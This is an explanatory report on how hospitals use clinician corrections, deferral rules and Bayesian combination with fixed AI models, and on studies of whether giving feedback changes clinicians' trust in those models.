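A memory that contains only corrections can make an accurate model worse. Suppose ten similar patients each had a predicted risk of 0.30, and three turned out to have the disease. The predictions were accurate on average, but all ten were below the threshold of 0.50. Doctors therefore corrected the three missed cases to "positive" and had no reason to correct the other seven. The next similar patient would match three positive corrections and get a risk of 0.58, almost twice the true figure. If doctors had also confirmed the seven negative cases and the software averaged all ten, the risk would stay at 0.30. A correction memory therefore needs to store cases the model got right as well as those it got wrong.

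It also helps to store the correct answer, not just whether the model got it right. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this outside medicine with a fixed language model that handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers. The model attempted each request four times and saved a lesson after each attempt. Its success rate was 1.6 times the rate without a memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times the rate without a memory when it also received the correct actions after each failure.

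Even a bare verdict helped in this experiment, unlike in the hospital cases, probably because the same request came back and the model could avoid what had failed before. No later patient will exactly repeat an earlier one. The feedback was also free of errors by design, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

### Corrected outlines in medical images

Clinicians often need the outline of an organ or tumour on a scan before they plan radiotherapy or measure a heart. Drawing these outlines is called segmentation, and it suits a correction memory well because a corrected outline shows exactly what the model should have drawn.

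*From Weight-Space to Memory-Space Adaptation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemSeg-Agent, a system that reuses corrected outlines. It is based on SAM2, a general segmentation model designed to use earlier images and their outlines when it processes a new one. SAM2's weights stay fixed. When a clinician corrects an outline, the software encodes the image and the outline together as a memory entry. If the image is very similar to one already in the memory, the software merges the two entries by moving the old one part of the way towards the new one. Otherwise it adds a separate entry. For each later image, it retrieves the most similar entries and combines them with a permanent memory learned from the original training data.

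The researchers built the permanent memory from one collection of heart ultrasound images and tested the system on eight patients from another. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 100%. The permanent memory alone scored 90.5% on the original collection but only 19.8% on the new patients. With stored corrections, the system scored 77.9% on the new patients.

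Software made these corrections instead of clinicians, supplying the reference outline whenever the Dice score fell below 50%. Clinicians would probably also correct outlines with smaller errors, and their corrections would vary.

The test also required many corrections. When the software stored each one separately, it finished with 29 entries for the left ventricle and 114 for the left atrium, which implies 143 corrected outlines for eight patients. Merging similar entries reduced the total to 62 with little change in accuracy.

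Some of the benefit may have been limited to the patient whose images were corrected. The store of corrections was empty when the first patient arrived, yet the scores for the left atrium come to about 80% for the first three patients and 70% for the last five. The most likely explanation is that correcting one image helped the system outline later images from the same scan, which look almost identical. A second test provides better evidence that corrections can help later patients. When the researchers moved the system from abdominal to heart MRI scans, scores rose over successive patients as corrections accumulated.

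### Error notes for clinical coding

In clinical coding, staff translate a patient's notes into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which hospitals use for billing and research. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one language model, GPT-5, both as a coder that proposes codes and as a reviewer that removes those without enough support.

The system first coded 25 discharge summaries, and the researchers found 1,028 mismatches between its codes and those in the billing records. For each mismatch, a language model wrote an explanation and a general lesson, such as to check for long-term conditions or to reject a diagnosis that the doctor had mentioned only as a possibility. The software combined similar lessons and gave priority to the most common ones. It added lessons from missed codes to the coder's prompt and lessons from wrong codes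 to the reviewer's, without searching for similar cases.

On 150 other discharge summaries, the F1 score for procedure codes, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 11.5% to 17.4%. It improved for 65 summaries and got worse for 24. For diagnosis codes, it rose from 41.1% to 42.6%, which could be due to chance.

On 250 summaries from a newer database, the error notes raised the positive predictive value for diagnosis codes from 36.1% to 40.3% but lowered sensitivity from 48.0% to 44.8%. The F1 score hardly changed. With the notes, the system assigned fewer codes, much as it would have with a higher threshold.

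The way the lessons were written seemed to matter. The F1 score for procedure codes was 12.1% when the researchers gave the system examples of its past errors without turning them into lessons, and 11.7% when they gave it a general summary of the errors. Both were close to the 11.5% it scored without any memory. However, the researchers did not test whether the structured lessons were significantly better than these alternatives.

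The feedback came from billing records, which the researchers treated as correct, rather than from clinicians or professional coders. Some of the billed codes had no support in the discharge summary, and the language model put about a quarter of the mismatches in this group. The evidence for those codes may have been elsewhere in the patient's record, so a lesson based on such a mismatch could encourage the system to guess. Even with the notes, the system performed far too poorly on procedure codes to work without human coders.

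### Turning corrections into rules

A third approach turns corrections into rules that people can read. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents FD-SCoPE, a system that does this for questions about cancer trials. It works with a table of 159 trial records and does not use patients' records.

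Some questions are about facts that the table contains only indirectly. For example, a clinician might want to know which platinum drug each trial used, but the table gives the whole treatment as free text. FD-SCoPE can write a short program that extracts the drug's name. When an expert corrects its answers, FD-SCoPE writes a program that produces the right values, checks it and saves it for later questions of the same kind.

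The researchers simulated expert corrections by giving the system the reference answers to 299 questions, from which it produced 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the share of correct values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. Some of this improvement could have come from storing answers about particular trials, so they repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. For the other half, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from rules that also worked for new trials.

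The benefit varied across the 31 kinds of question, with 10 improving by more than one percentage point and 20 changing by less than one. Questions about dosing schedules improved most, with their F1 score rising from 21.0% to 93.1%. But for 17 questions about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, the score fell from 100% to 5.9%, because the system reused a rule it had learned for a related kind of question.

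The same thing could happen on a ward. Suppose doctors repeatedly dismiss sepsis alerts for patients with a fast heart rate after hip replacements, and the system turns their corrections into a rule that silences these alerts after any surgery. The rule might pass a check on other hip patients and still be dangerous after bowel surgery, where infection is more likely. Overall accuracy might even improve, as it did for FD-SCoPE. A surgeon could read the rule and see that it was too broad, which isn't possible with an encoded outline. Roy Choudhury and colleagues say an expert must approve each rule before the system uses it.

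### Irrelevant and outdated entries

A correction memory can fail even if every correction in it was right for the patient it was made for. The software always retrieves the nearest stored cases, even if none is similar enough to be useful. Suppose the 67-year-old woman with pneumonia has a predicted sepsis risk of 0.22, and the three nearest cases in the memory are patients with fast heart rates after surgery, whom doctors correctly labelled "no sepsis". With *w* = 0.4, her risk falls to 0.13, below the threshold of 0.15, and her alert disappears. A minimum similarity for retrieval would reduce this danger, but only if cases that are similar in the index are also clinically similar. Two scans might have similar lists of numbers because they came from the same machine, even though the patients have different diseases.

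Chen, Gao and colleagues tested MemSeg-Agent with no relevant entries in its memory. The Dice score was at most 0.26% when the entries came from unrelated images or had shuffled labels, and it was equally low with an empty memory. The test therefore shows how much MemSeg-Agent depends on relevant entries, but not how much harm a few bad entries would do among many good ones.

A relevant correction can also become outdated when a hospital changes its guidelines, laboratory tests or definition of a disease. In the Boston hospitals, one definition of sepsis identified more than twice as many cases as another. If a hospital switched between them, many of its stored labels would become wrong. Ghaffari and colleagues did not test their system with outdated or corrupted notes.

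Stored corrections can remain useful after the model is replaced. In the banking experiment, Tablan and colleagues gave two language models each other's stored lessons, and each did better than it had without a memory. Those lessons described the bank's policies, which had not changed. But a note written to offset one model's tendency to overestimate risk could do harm if the new model did not have that tendency.

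Adding a correction may not be enough if the old information stays in place. Suppose a system's saved summary of a patient's record names her old blood thinner, and a doctor adds that she now takes a different one. To answer whether her blood thinner is safe with her kidney function, the system has to combine the new drug's name with her test results. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested questions of this kind with invented texts, using a model that answered from a saved reading of an outdated text with a correction alongside it. When a question required two facts, the model used the correction only about a third of the time. After 512 revisions had accumulated, it used the right revision less than a tenth of the time.

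The decline was much smaller with the same amount of text but no revisions, so length alone did not explain it. Even when a search ranked the right correction first, the model was still at least 64 percentage points less accurate than when it read the whole updated text. Accuracy did not decline this way on questions that needed only one fact. These results come from one small model, so the exact rates may not apply to hospital systems, but they are still a good reason to replace outdated information instead of storing corrections beside it.

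### Conflicting and false entries

When two clinicians correct similar cases differently, averaging their corrections hides the disagreement. In the earlier example, a doctor who saw a risk of 0.45 could not tell that it came from two "positive" corrections and one "negative". If the software showed her the three cases, she could judge which was most like her patient.

If two radiologists draw different outlines on nearly identical images, MemSeg-Agent may merge the outlines into one entry that matches neither. The hospital could not later remove one radiologist's contribution without rebuilding the entry.

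Shepard found that the model used an update more than nine times out of ten when the update named the question it answered, but only about one time in ten when it gave just a labelled value. The model adopted a false value that named the question almost as readily as a true one. A note that begins "For patients with chest pain and one normal troponin test" might therefore strongly influence the man's care, whether it went on to recommend a repeat test or immediate discharge.

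Clinicians can make wrong corrections in good faith. In the Kenyan trial, most of the reviewed alerts that clinicians did not follow contained good advice. If the software had stored each rejection as a correction, it could have withheld good advice from later patients. Someone therefore needs to check each correction before the software stores it, ideally against the patient's outcome.

A wrong entry in the memory can affect every similar patient until someone finds it. But it is easier to undo than a mistake learned through retraining. If the hospital has kept entries separate and recorded each version of the memory, staff can delete the wrong entry and see which patients' results it changed.

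## Combining the clinician's judgement with the model's score

A hospital can estimate the current patient's risk by combining the model's score with the clinician's opinion. It treats the opinion as evidence, much like a laboratory result, and gives it a weight that depends on how often the clinician has been right. An override instead replaces the score with the opinion, and a correction memory saves the opinion for later patients.

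### The opinion as a test result

Suppose the model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%. Before seeing the score, her doctor examines her and answers "yes" or "no" to whether she has sepsis. In past cases he said "yes" for 70% of the patients who had it and "no" for 80% of those who did not, so his sensitivity is 0.7 and his specificity is 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest when written in odds, *p* / (1 − *p*):

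new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how often the doctor gives an answer for patients with sepsis, divided by how often the doctor gives it for patients without sepsis. For "yes" it is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and for "no" it is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. If the model scores a patient's risk at 20%, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying them by the ratio for "yes" gives odds of 0.875, which is a risk of 47%, and multiplying by the ratio for "no" gives 0.094, a risk of 9%.

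| Doctor's answer | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Risk after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | 16 | 30 | 47% |
| No | 6 | 64 | 70 | 9% |

With an alert threshold of 15%, the doctor's "no" would close this patient's alert. If he had overridden the alert instead, the software would have treated his answer as final. Under the formula, the alert would return if the model's own estimate later rose above 32%.

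The doctor's sensitivity is an estimate. If it came from 20 patients with sepsis, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%, and the patient's risk after a "yes" could be anywhere from 38% to 52%. Few doctors see enough patients with sepsis to narrow that range, so a hospital would probably have to pool records from many doctors, which would give the best and worst doctors' judgements the same weight.

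In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) use the same approach for tasks with more than two possible answers. They replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true class. They also recalibrate the model first, because the formula assumes that the model's score is the true risk.

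### When the doctor and the model make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the doctor recognises 70% of sepsis cases whatever the model's score, and that his false alarm rate doesn't depend on the score either. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Kerrigan and colleagues adopt it to keep their method simple, since modelling the person and the software jointly would take more assumptions and parameters.

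On a ward the assumption is doubtful, because the doctor and the model rely on much of the same information. A patient with sepsis but no fever may look well to the doctor and also get a low score from the model. Suppose that, among the 100 patients who score 20%, the doctor recognises only 10 of the 20 with sepsis and wrongly says "yes" for 24 of the 80 without it. A "yes" then means a risk of 29% (10 of 34), and a "no" means 15% (10 of 66). The formula would still give 47% and 9%. Relying on it would close the alerts of all 66 patients with a "no", and ten of them would have sepsis, compared with the six or so it predicts.

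*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a finding from breast screening that lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. It proposes that hospitals audit clinicians and models on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. If a radiologist and a model each missed 20% of cancers independently, they would both miss the same 4%. If an audit found that they both missed 12%, the radiologist's "no" would add much less reassurance than the formula assumes. Hospitals could run this audit only where they can establish the right answer for each case.

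In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove that when a model's errors are negatively correlated with a person's, the person can use the model's predictions in a way that guarantees better decisions on average. They looked for this pattern in forecasting benchmarks, not in medical data.

A hospital can also use its own records to estimate how much the clinician's opinion adds to the score. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes methods that leave the original model unchanged and fit a second model to combine its predictions with the person's answers. In the example above, the second model could estimate that a "yes" multiplies the odds by about 1.7 instead of 3.5. Fitting it would require past cases with a score, an opinion and a confirmed outcome, including patients who never triggered an alert.

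### Asking before or after the score appears

A doctor who has already seen the score may base part of her answer on it. Suppose she has no firm view and says "yes" because the software raised an alert. The formula would increase the estimated risk from 20% to 47%, although she has added no information about the patient. If the software then showed 47% to a colleague who agreed for the same reason, the estimate would reach 75%, because the formula would have counted the same evidence three times.

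Asking for the clinician's opinion before showing the model's score can prevent anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one sees. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which provides health care for pets. The risk of anchoring was higher when they saw the AI's findings together with the image than when they saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The experiment was small and used images of animals, so the size of the effect in hospitals could differ.

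Recording the clinician's first opinion also lets a hospital see what the software changed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which participants gave a diagnosis before receiving any AI help. In the largest, 274 medical professionals from across Europe assessed endoscopies, first alone and then with help from a simulated AI system. Researchers can compare the two answers for each case to see which doctors the software corrected and which it misled.

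For sepsis alerts, it is difficult to ask clinicians for their judgement before they know the score, because the alert shows that it is high. A hospital could instead use judgements that doctors make about every patient at admission or on daily rounds. The expected discharge dates at Hartford HealthCare would work if staff entered them before looking at the model's green marks.

If doctors have to see the score first, an analyst can still avoid counting the score twice by measuring the doctors' sensitivity and specificity separately for patients with low, medium and high scores. Among patients with the same score, a doctor who merely repeated it would say "yes" equally often for those with and without sepsis. Her likelihood ratio would be 1, so her answer would leave the risk unchanged. This method requires enough confirmed cases in each band of scores.

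### Choosing who decides

In deferral, a hospital chooses whether to use the model's answer or the clinician's for each case, instead of merging the two. A simple rule uses the model's score to either accept the model's answer or pass the case to a clinician. An analyst fits this rule to past scores, clinicians' decisions and confirmed outcomes, so clinicians' judgements have a lasting effect on how cases are assigned while the model stays fixed.

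In an invented example, a breast-screening model recalls every woman who scores above a cut-off for further tests. Just above the cut-off are 200 past scans, 20 of them with cancer. The radiologist missed six of the cancers and cleared 150 of the healthy women, so deferring to the radiologist on these scans would spare 150 women an unnecessary recall but miss six cancers. Near the top of the scale are 100 scans, 80 of them with cancer, and the radiologist missed ten cancers and cleared 12 healthy women. If the hospital considers a missed cancer as bad as ten unnecessary recalls, the six missed cancers in the first group are as bad as 60 unnecessary recalls. That is less than the 150 avoided, so the hospital should defer to the radiologist on that group. It should leave the second group to the model, because ten missed cancers are as bad as 100 unnecessary recalls and only 12 would be avoided.

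The model recalls nobody who scores below the cut-off, so deferring those scans to the radiologist catches the cancers the radiologist finds but also adds the radiologist's false recalls. Such a rule uses only the score, so it always makes the same deferral decision for two scans with the same score, even if a radiologist would find one easy and the other hard.

### CoDoC

The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google researchers and their collaborators. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described it in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. CoDoC makes the comparison above at every possible score. Because there may be very few cancers at a single score, it first smooths the counts into curves. This gave nearly the same results as simply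 searching for the best cut-offs in datasets with many past cases, and better results when cases were scarce.

The main test used mammograms that two English screening centres collected from 25,856 women between 2012 and 2015. Doctors confirmed breast cancer by biopsy in 414 of the women within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had accepted the model's answer for some women and used the readers' recorded decision for the rest.

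| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When set to favour specificity, CoDoC did slightly better than the two readers on both measures. It would have reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20% fewer.

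For every 2,000 women, the setting for sensitivity would have found about one more cancer than the two readers, but it would also have recalled about 20 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as "non-inferior", but their test allowed it to be up to five percentage points lower.

They also tried CoDoC at a US screening centre whose patients had not been in the model's training data. The model performed worse there than in the UK. The researchers left the model unchanged and fitted only the deferral rule, using 8,783 local cases. On other cases from the same centre, CoDoC would have found as many cancers as a single radiologist while cutting recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 and human readings by 55%. This is the study's strongest evidence that a hospital can adapt to a model's weaknesses without changing its weights.

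Deferral did not always help. The researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, to test five commercial systems that select patients for a tuberculosis test. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems but did not significantly improve the two best. To check whether a better deferral rule could have improved these two, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it divide the scores into as many as ten ranges for deferral and fitting it directly to the test data. It still gained almost nothing. The radiologists were weaker than these two systems, and the scores could not be used to identify the cases where a radiologist would have been right and the system wrong.

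All of these results come from simulations with past cases. The simulations assume that radiologists would make the same decisions if they read only the deferred mammograms, but reading only uncertain scans all day might change how readily they recall women. Google funded the study and employed most of its authors. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to confirm the benefit.

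CoDoC would also reduce the feedback available for later adjustments, because no radiologist would look at the scans it leaves to the model. If the model began to miss a new kind of lesion at low scores, nobody would be able to tell. A hospital could guard against this by sending a random sample of those scans to radiologists.

### Nurses who screen the alerts

At Kaiser Permanente, a US health care organisation, people rather than a rule decide which of a model's alerts reach the ward. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the risk that a hospital patient will need an unplanned transfer to intensive care or die on the ward within the next 12 hours. It raises an alert when that risk is at least 8%, which produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. More than nine in ten patients at the 8% threshold will not deteriorate in that time, so sending every alert straight to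 the ward would often interrupt staff for little reason.

The alerts go first to specially trained nurses who work remotely. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020), these nurses use the patient's record to judge whether anyone needs to intervene in person. If so, they contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician may move the patient to intensive care, arrange palliative care, or do both. The remote nurses see the alert before they form an opinion, but no formula combines that opinion with the model's score as if it were separate evidence. They can stop false alerts but cannot recover cases the model misses, and its sensitivity at this threshold is only 49%.

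In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar, Liu and colleagues studied the programme as it spread to 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and February 2019. They retrospectively calculated scores for patients at hospitals that had not yet started the programme, so they could compare patients whose alerts led to a response with patients who would have triggered an alert.

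| | Programme running | Programme not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

After adjustment for severity of illness, other patient characteristics, differences between hospitals and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). To check whether attention to these patients had harmed others, the researchers also looked at patients who never reached the threshold, and found that their mortality was about the same with and without the programme.

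The study was not a randomised trial. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and other outcomes started the programme first, in random order, and the order for the other 16 depended on practical and geographic considerations. Most of the comparison patients were therefore treated earlier, when other care may also have been different. The programme introduced staff training, new procedures for palliative care, and rapid-response nurses who were on duty day and night and had no patients of their own. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant change in vital-sign checks or treatments that could explain the lower mortality, but could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture.

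The study also does not show how much the screening helped, because none of the 19 hospitals sent unscreened alerts to the ward. Escobar and colleagues mention two other studies that suggest screening may matter. In a randomised trial, clinicians received alerts from an early-warning system, and patients had shorter stays but no change in deaths or admissions to intensive care. In the second study, ward nurses largely ignored an automated score that produced too many alerts. However, these programmes differed from Kaiser Permanente's in many other ways. Kaiser Permanente could also spread the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which a single hospital could not do.

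### Pooled results on clinicians and AI

In most hospitals, the clinician sees the model's output and decides how much weight to give it, without using a formula. Whether this works depends on whether the results are compared with those of the clinician alone or the model alone. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases, a model alone in 85%, and the doctor using the model in 82%. Using the model improves the doctor's accuracy by seven percentage points, but the result is still three points below the model's accuracy alone.

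Research across many fields shows the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes further results from the same analysis, including that teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. People who are less accurate than the software presumably reject too many of its correct answers, which resembles the problem CoDoC faced with the two best tuberculosis systems.

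Most of these experiments may have given people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers in the original review and argues that the review reached its pessimistic conclusion because the experiments' designs paid too little attention to learning. A clinician who uses the same model for months and finds out what happened to her patients might do better than the average participant, although she could also develop bad habits.

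Liu, Zhang and colleagues analysed 52 studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025). According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, working with AI raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points, but most teams did not outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse.

A hospital that will not let a model act alone may have reason enough to use one if its clinicians do better with it than without it. But most of the evidence concerns accuracy on individual tasks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits for teams. The studies usually measured short-term performance and seldom measured what happened to patients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, describe the evidence on clinicians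 who work with language models as preliminary and highly uncertain. They call for trials at several hospitals that test the tools in everyday care and prioritize measuring errors and safety.

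## Whether feedback loops improve understanding and trust

Experiments give mixed support to the idea that doctors trust a model more when they can correct its inputs or ask for a different threshold. The idea seems natural because these doctors have more control over the model than those who only receive its output, and Das and colleagues list clinicians' trust among the advantages of override. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because researchers use "trust" for what people say about a system, for how accurate they think it is and for how often they agree with it.

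### Attitudes, estimates and behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help them in an uncertain situation. Reliance is how often the person follows the system's output. One can be high while the other is low. A doctor may trust a sepsis model but rarely act on it, because its alerts usually arrive after she has started treatment. Another may doubt the model but still follow it on a night shift when he has no time to examine every patient. Appropriate reliance means following the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

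Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In one short version, people rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. The researchers then combine the three ratings into one score. A doctor who found a simple alert very easy to follow but thought it was usually wrong would score near the middle of the scale.

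Survey questions are even broader. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* reports that 165 of 201 physicians (82.1%) said they trusted AI recommendations, 99 of them strongly, and that 128 (63.7%) said AI would always need human oversight. Those answers are compatible, but neither measures how many wrong recommendations these physicians would follow.

A second measure is perceived accuracy, a person's estimate of how often the system is right. Researchers can compare this estimate with the system's actual accuracy, which they can't do with a trust score. However, a doctor who correctly believes that the system is right 80% of the time may not know which patients it gets wrong.

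The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's. It measures behaviour, but it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without help. Agreement with a wrong answer also counts the same as agreement with a right one. Suppose three dermatologists each use a model that is right about 70 of 100 skin images, and each image has only two possible diagnoses.

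| Dermatologist | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Agreement rate | Dermatologist's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 of 70 | 19 of 30 | 81% | 73% |
| B | 62 of 70 | 4 of 30 | 66% | 88% |
| C | 44 of 70 | 22 of 30 | 66% | 52% |

Dermatologists B and C have the same agreement rate, but B relies on the model well and C relies on it badly. Telling them apart requires a confirmed diagnosis for every image.

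Some researchers now measure attitudes and behaviour in the same study. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, 21 short written cases each. For each case, they measured trust with three questions and separately recorded whether the participant accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation.

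### The case for control

People tend to stop using an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, even when it would still improve their results. Letting them fix the mistakes might prevent this. Suppose a doctor has received three false sepsis alerts, each caused by a mistyped breathing rate. She may conclude that the model is useless if she can only dismiss the alerts, but if she can correct the breathing rate and see the predicted risk fall, she learns that the data were wrong and that the model responds sensibly to the right number.

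In the best-known study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. This finding concerns reliance more than trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes a similar result with software that recommends academic citations. Users who could adjust the software's weights judged the same recommendations more relevant, and they often accepted one immediately after an adjustment.

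In a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues, pathologists used image-search software, and those who had tools for refining the search said they trusted the software more. This is closer to hospital work than citations are, but higher trust ratings don't show that the pathologists became better at spotting misleading results.

Research on human teams suggests that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input, and less if the leader asks for it and then ignores it. If the same holds for software, trust should rise when a model improves after feedback and fall when it does not.

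It is difficult to test in a working hospital whether giving feedback itself increases understanding and trust, because the feedback often improves the system too. If trust rises after doctors complain about false alerts and the hospital reduces them, the cause could be the consultation or the smaller number of false alerts. The same doubt applies to TREWS, whose developers both consulted clinicians and changed the alert rule. Honeycutt and his co-authors dealt with this problem by telling participants that a system was learning from their corrections when its outputs were fixed in advance.

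### Correcting errors can make them more memorable

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, recruited 153 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants reviewed 90 images, in three rounds of 30, with boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around human faces. The researchers had placed every box by hand. Some boxes surrounded objects that were not faces, and some faces had no box.

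All participants marked each result as correct or incorrect. One group also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would use the corrections to update itself between rounds, and added a 45-second wait each time to make the story believable. They told the other group that the answers would go to the research team afterwards.

Within each group, some participants saw the system's accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds. Others saw it fall from 90% to 70% or stay at 80%. Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images.

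People who corrected the system's errors gave lower trust ratings and lower estimates of accuracy, whether or not the system improved. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01) but modest. Making corrections explained about 5% of the variation in trust scores. The researchers had expected people who made corrections to trust the system more if it improved and less if it did not.

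The researchers detected no effect of rising or falling accuracy on trust. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because participants noticed when the system was getting better or worse. Among those who made corrections, participants who saw accuracy rise were also more likely than those who saw no change to agree that the system had used their input correctly.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them easier to remember. Participants could confirm a correct result quickly but had to work to fix a wrong one, so they spent much of their time on the system's failures. They may also have found the extra work annoying.

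In a hospital, the nearest equivalent is the choice between clicking "dismiss" and filling in a structured correction. A structured correction is more useful to the technical team, but it keeps the doctor's attention on the error for longer. If the effect carries over, the clinicians who give the best feedback could have the lowest opinion of the model. But clinicians might respond differently from online workers who spent about 14 minutes looking for faces, had no patients to care for and had to give feedback on every image.

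Besides making corrections, only one of the two groups believed that the system was learning, and some people in that group may have been disappointed when the same kinds of error came back.

### The 2026 experiments

The 2026 paper by Honeycutt and colleagues uses three experiments to separate these two explanations and then change the task. In all three, the system was right 80% of the time in every round.

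The face experiment had 107 participants in four groups, which combined two types of feedback with two explanations of its purpose. Participants either only marked results as correct or incorrect, or also corrected the boxes. The researchers told them either that the system was learning from their answers or that the answers were for quality control. The data for two of the groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this was an extension of that work, not an independent replication.

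Its abstract says that giving feedback lowered trust when there was an objectively correct answer. The face experiment's trust questionnaire does not support this, since neither the type of feedback nor the belief that the system was learning significantly affected the scores. The difference in estimated accuracy between people who corrected boxes and people who only marked results was also not significant, although it was right at the usual cut-off (p = 0.050). The only significant difference between feedback types was that people who corrected boxes were more inclined to say that the system had got worse over the three rounds.

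The 2020 study found the reverse, that corrections lowered trust but did not affect how much people thought the system had changed. Since the task was the same and some of the data were shared, corrections most plausibly have a small negative effect that appears on one measure or another depending on the sample. The face experiment was also smaller than the 2020 study, so it was less likely to detect a difference in trust.

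Telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference to any measure. This counts against the idea that people trust a system more simply because they believe it uses their feedback. But the people who were told this were only mildly convinced. On average, they rated their agreement that the system correctly used their feedback at 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

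For the other two experiments, the researchers built a simple program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It displayed the five words that most influenced each answer. To create mistakes that people could recognise, the researchers reversed the program's weights for three computing terms, including "hardware", so that it treated them as signs of history.

Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages. The researchers told two of the three groups that the program would learn from their feedback, though it did not. One of these groups corrected the program's answers and rated the relevance of the five words. The other did the same and also edited the list to show which words they thought mattered most. The third group gave no such feedback.

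| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 university students |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.389) | Not significant (p = 0.422) |
| Estimated accuracy over the three rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
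| True accuracy | 80% throughout | 80% throughout | 80% throughout |

The last experiment varied the order of the three sets of passages, in case an easier final set had made the program seem to improve. The result was much the same.

### Objective and subjective feedback

Honeycutt and colleagues explain the contrast between faces and text by the kind of judgement people had to make. A face is either in the box or not, so each correction fixes an obvious mistake. Which five words best identify a passage is partly a matter of opinion, so people may feel that editing the list teaches the program to think as they do, and seeing the program's own list may persuade them that its reasoning is better than they first thought.

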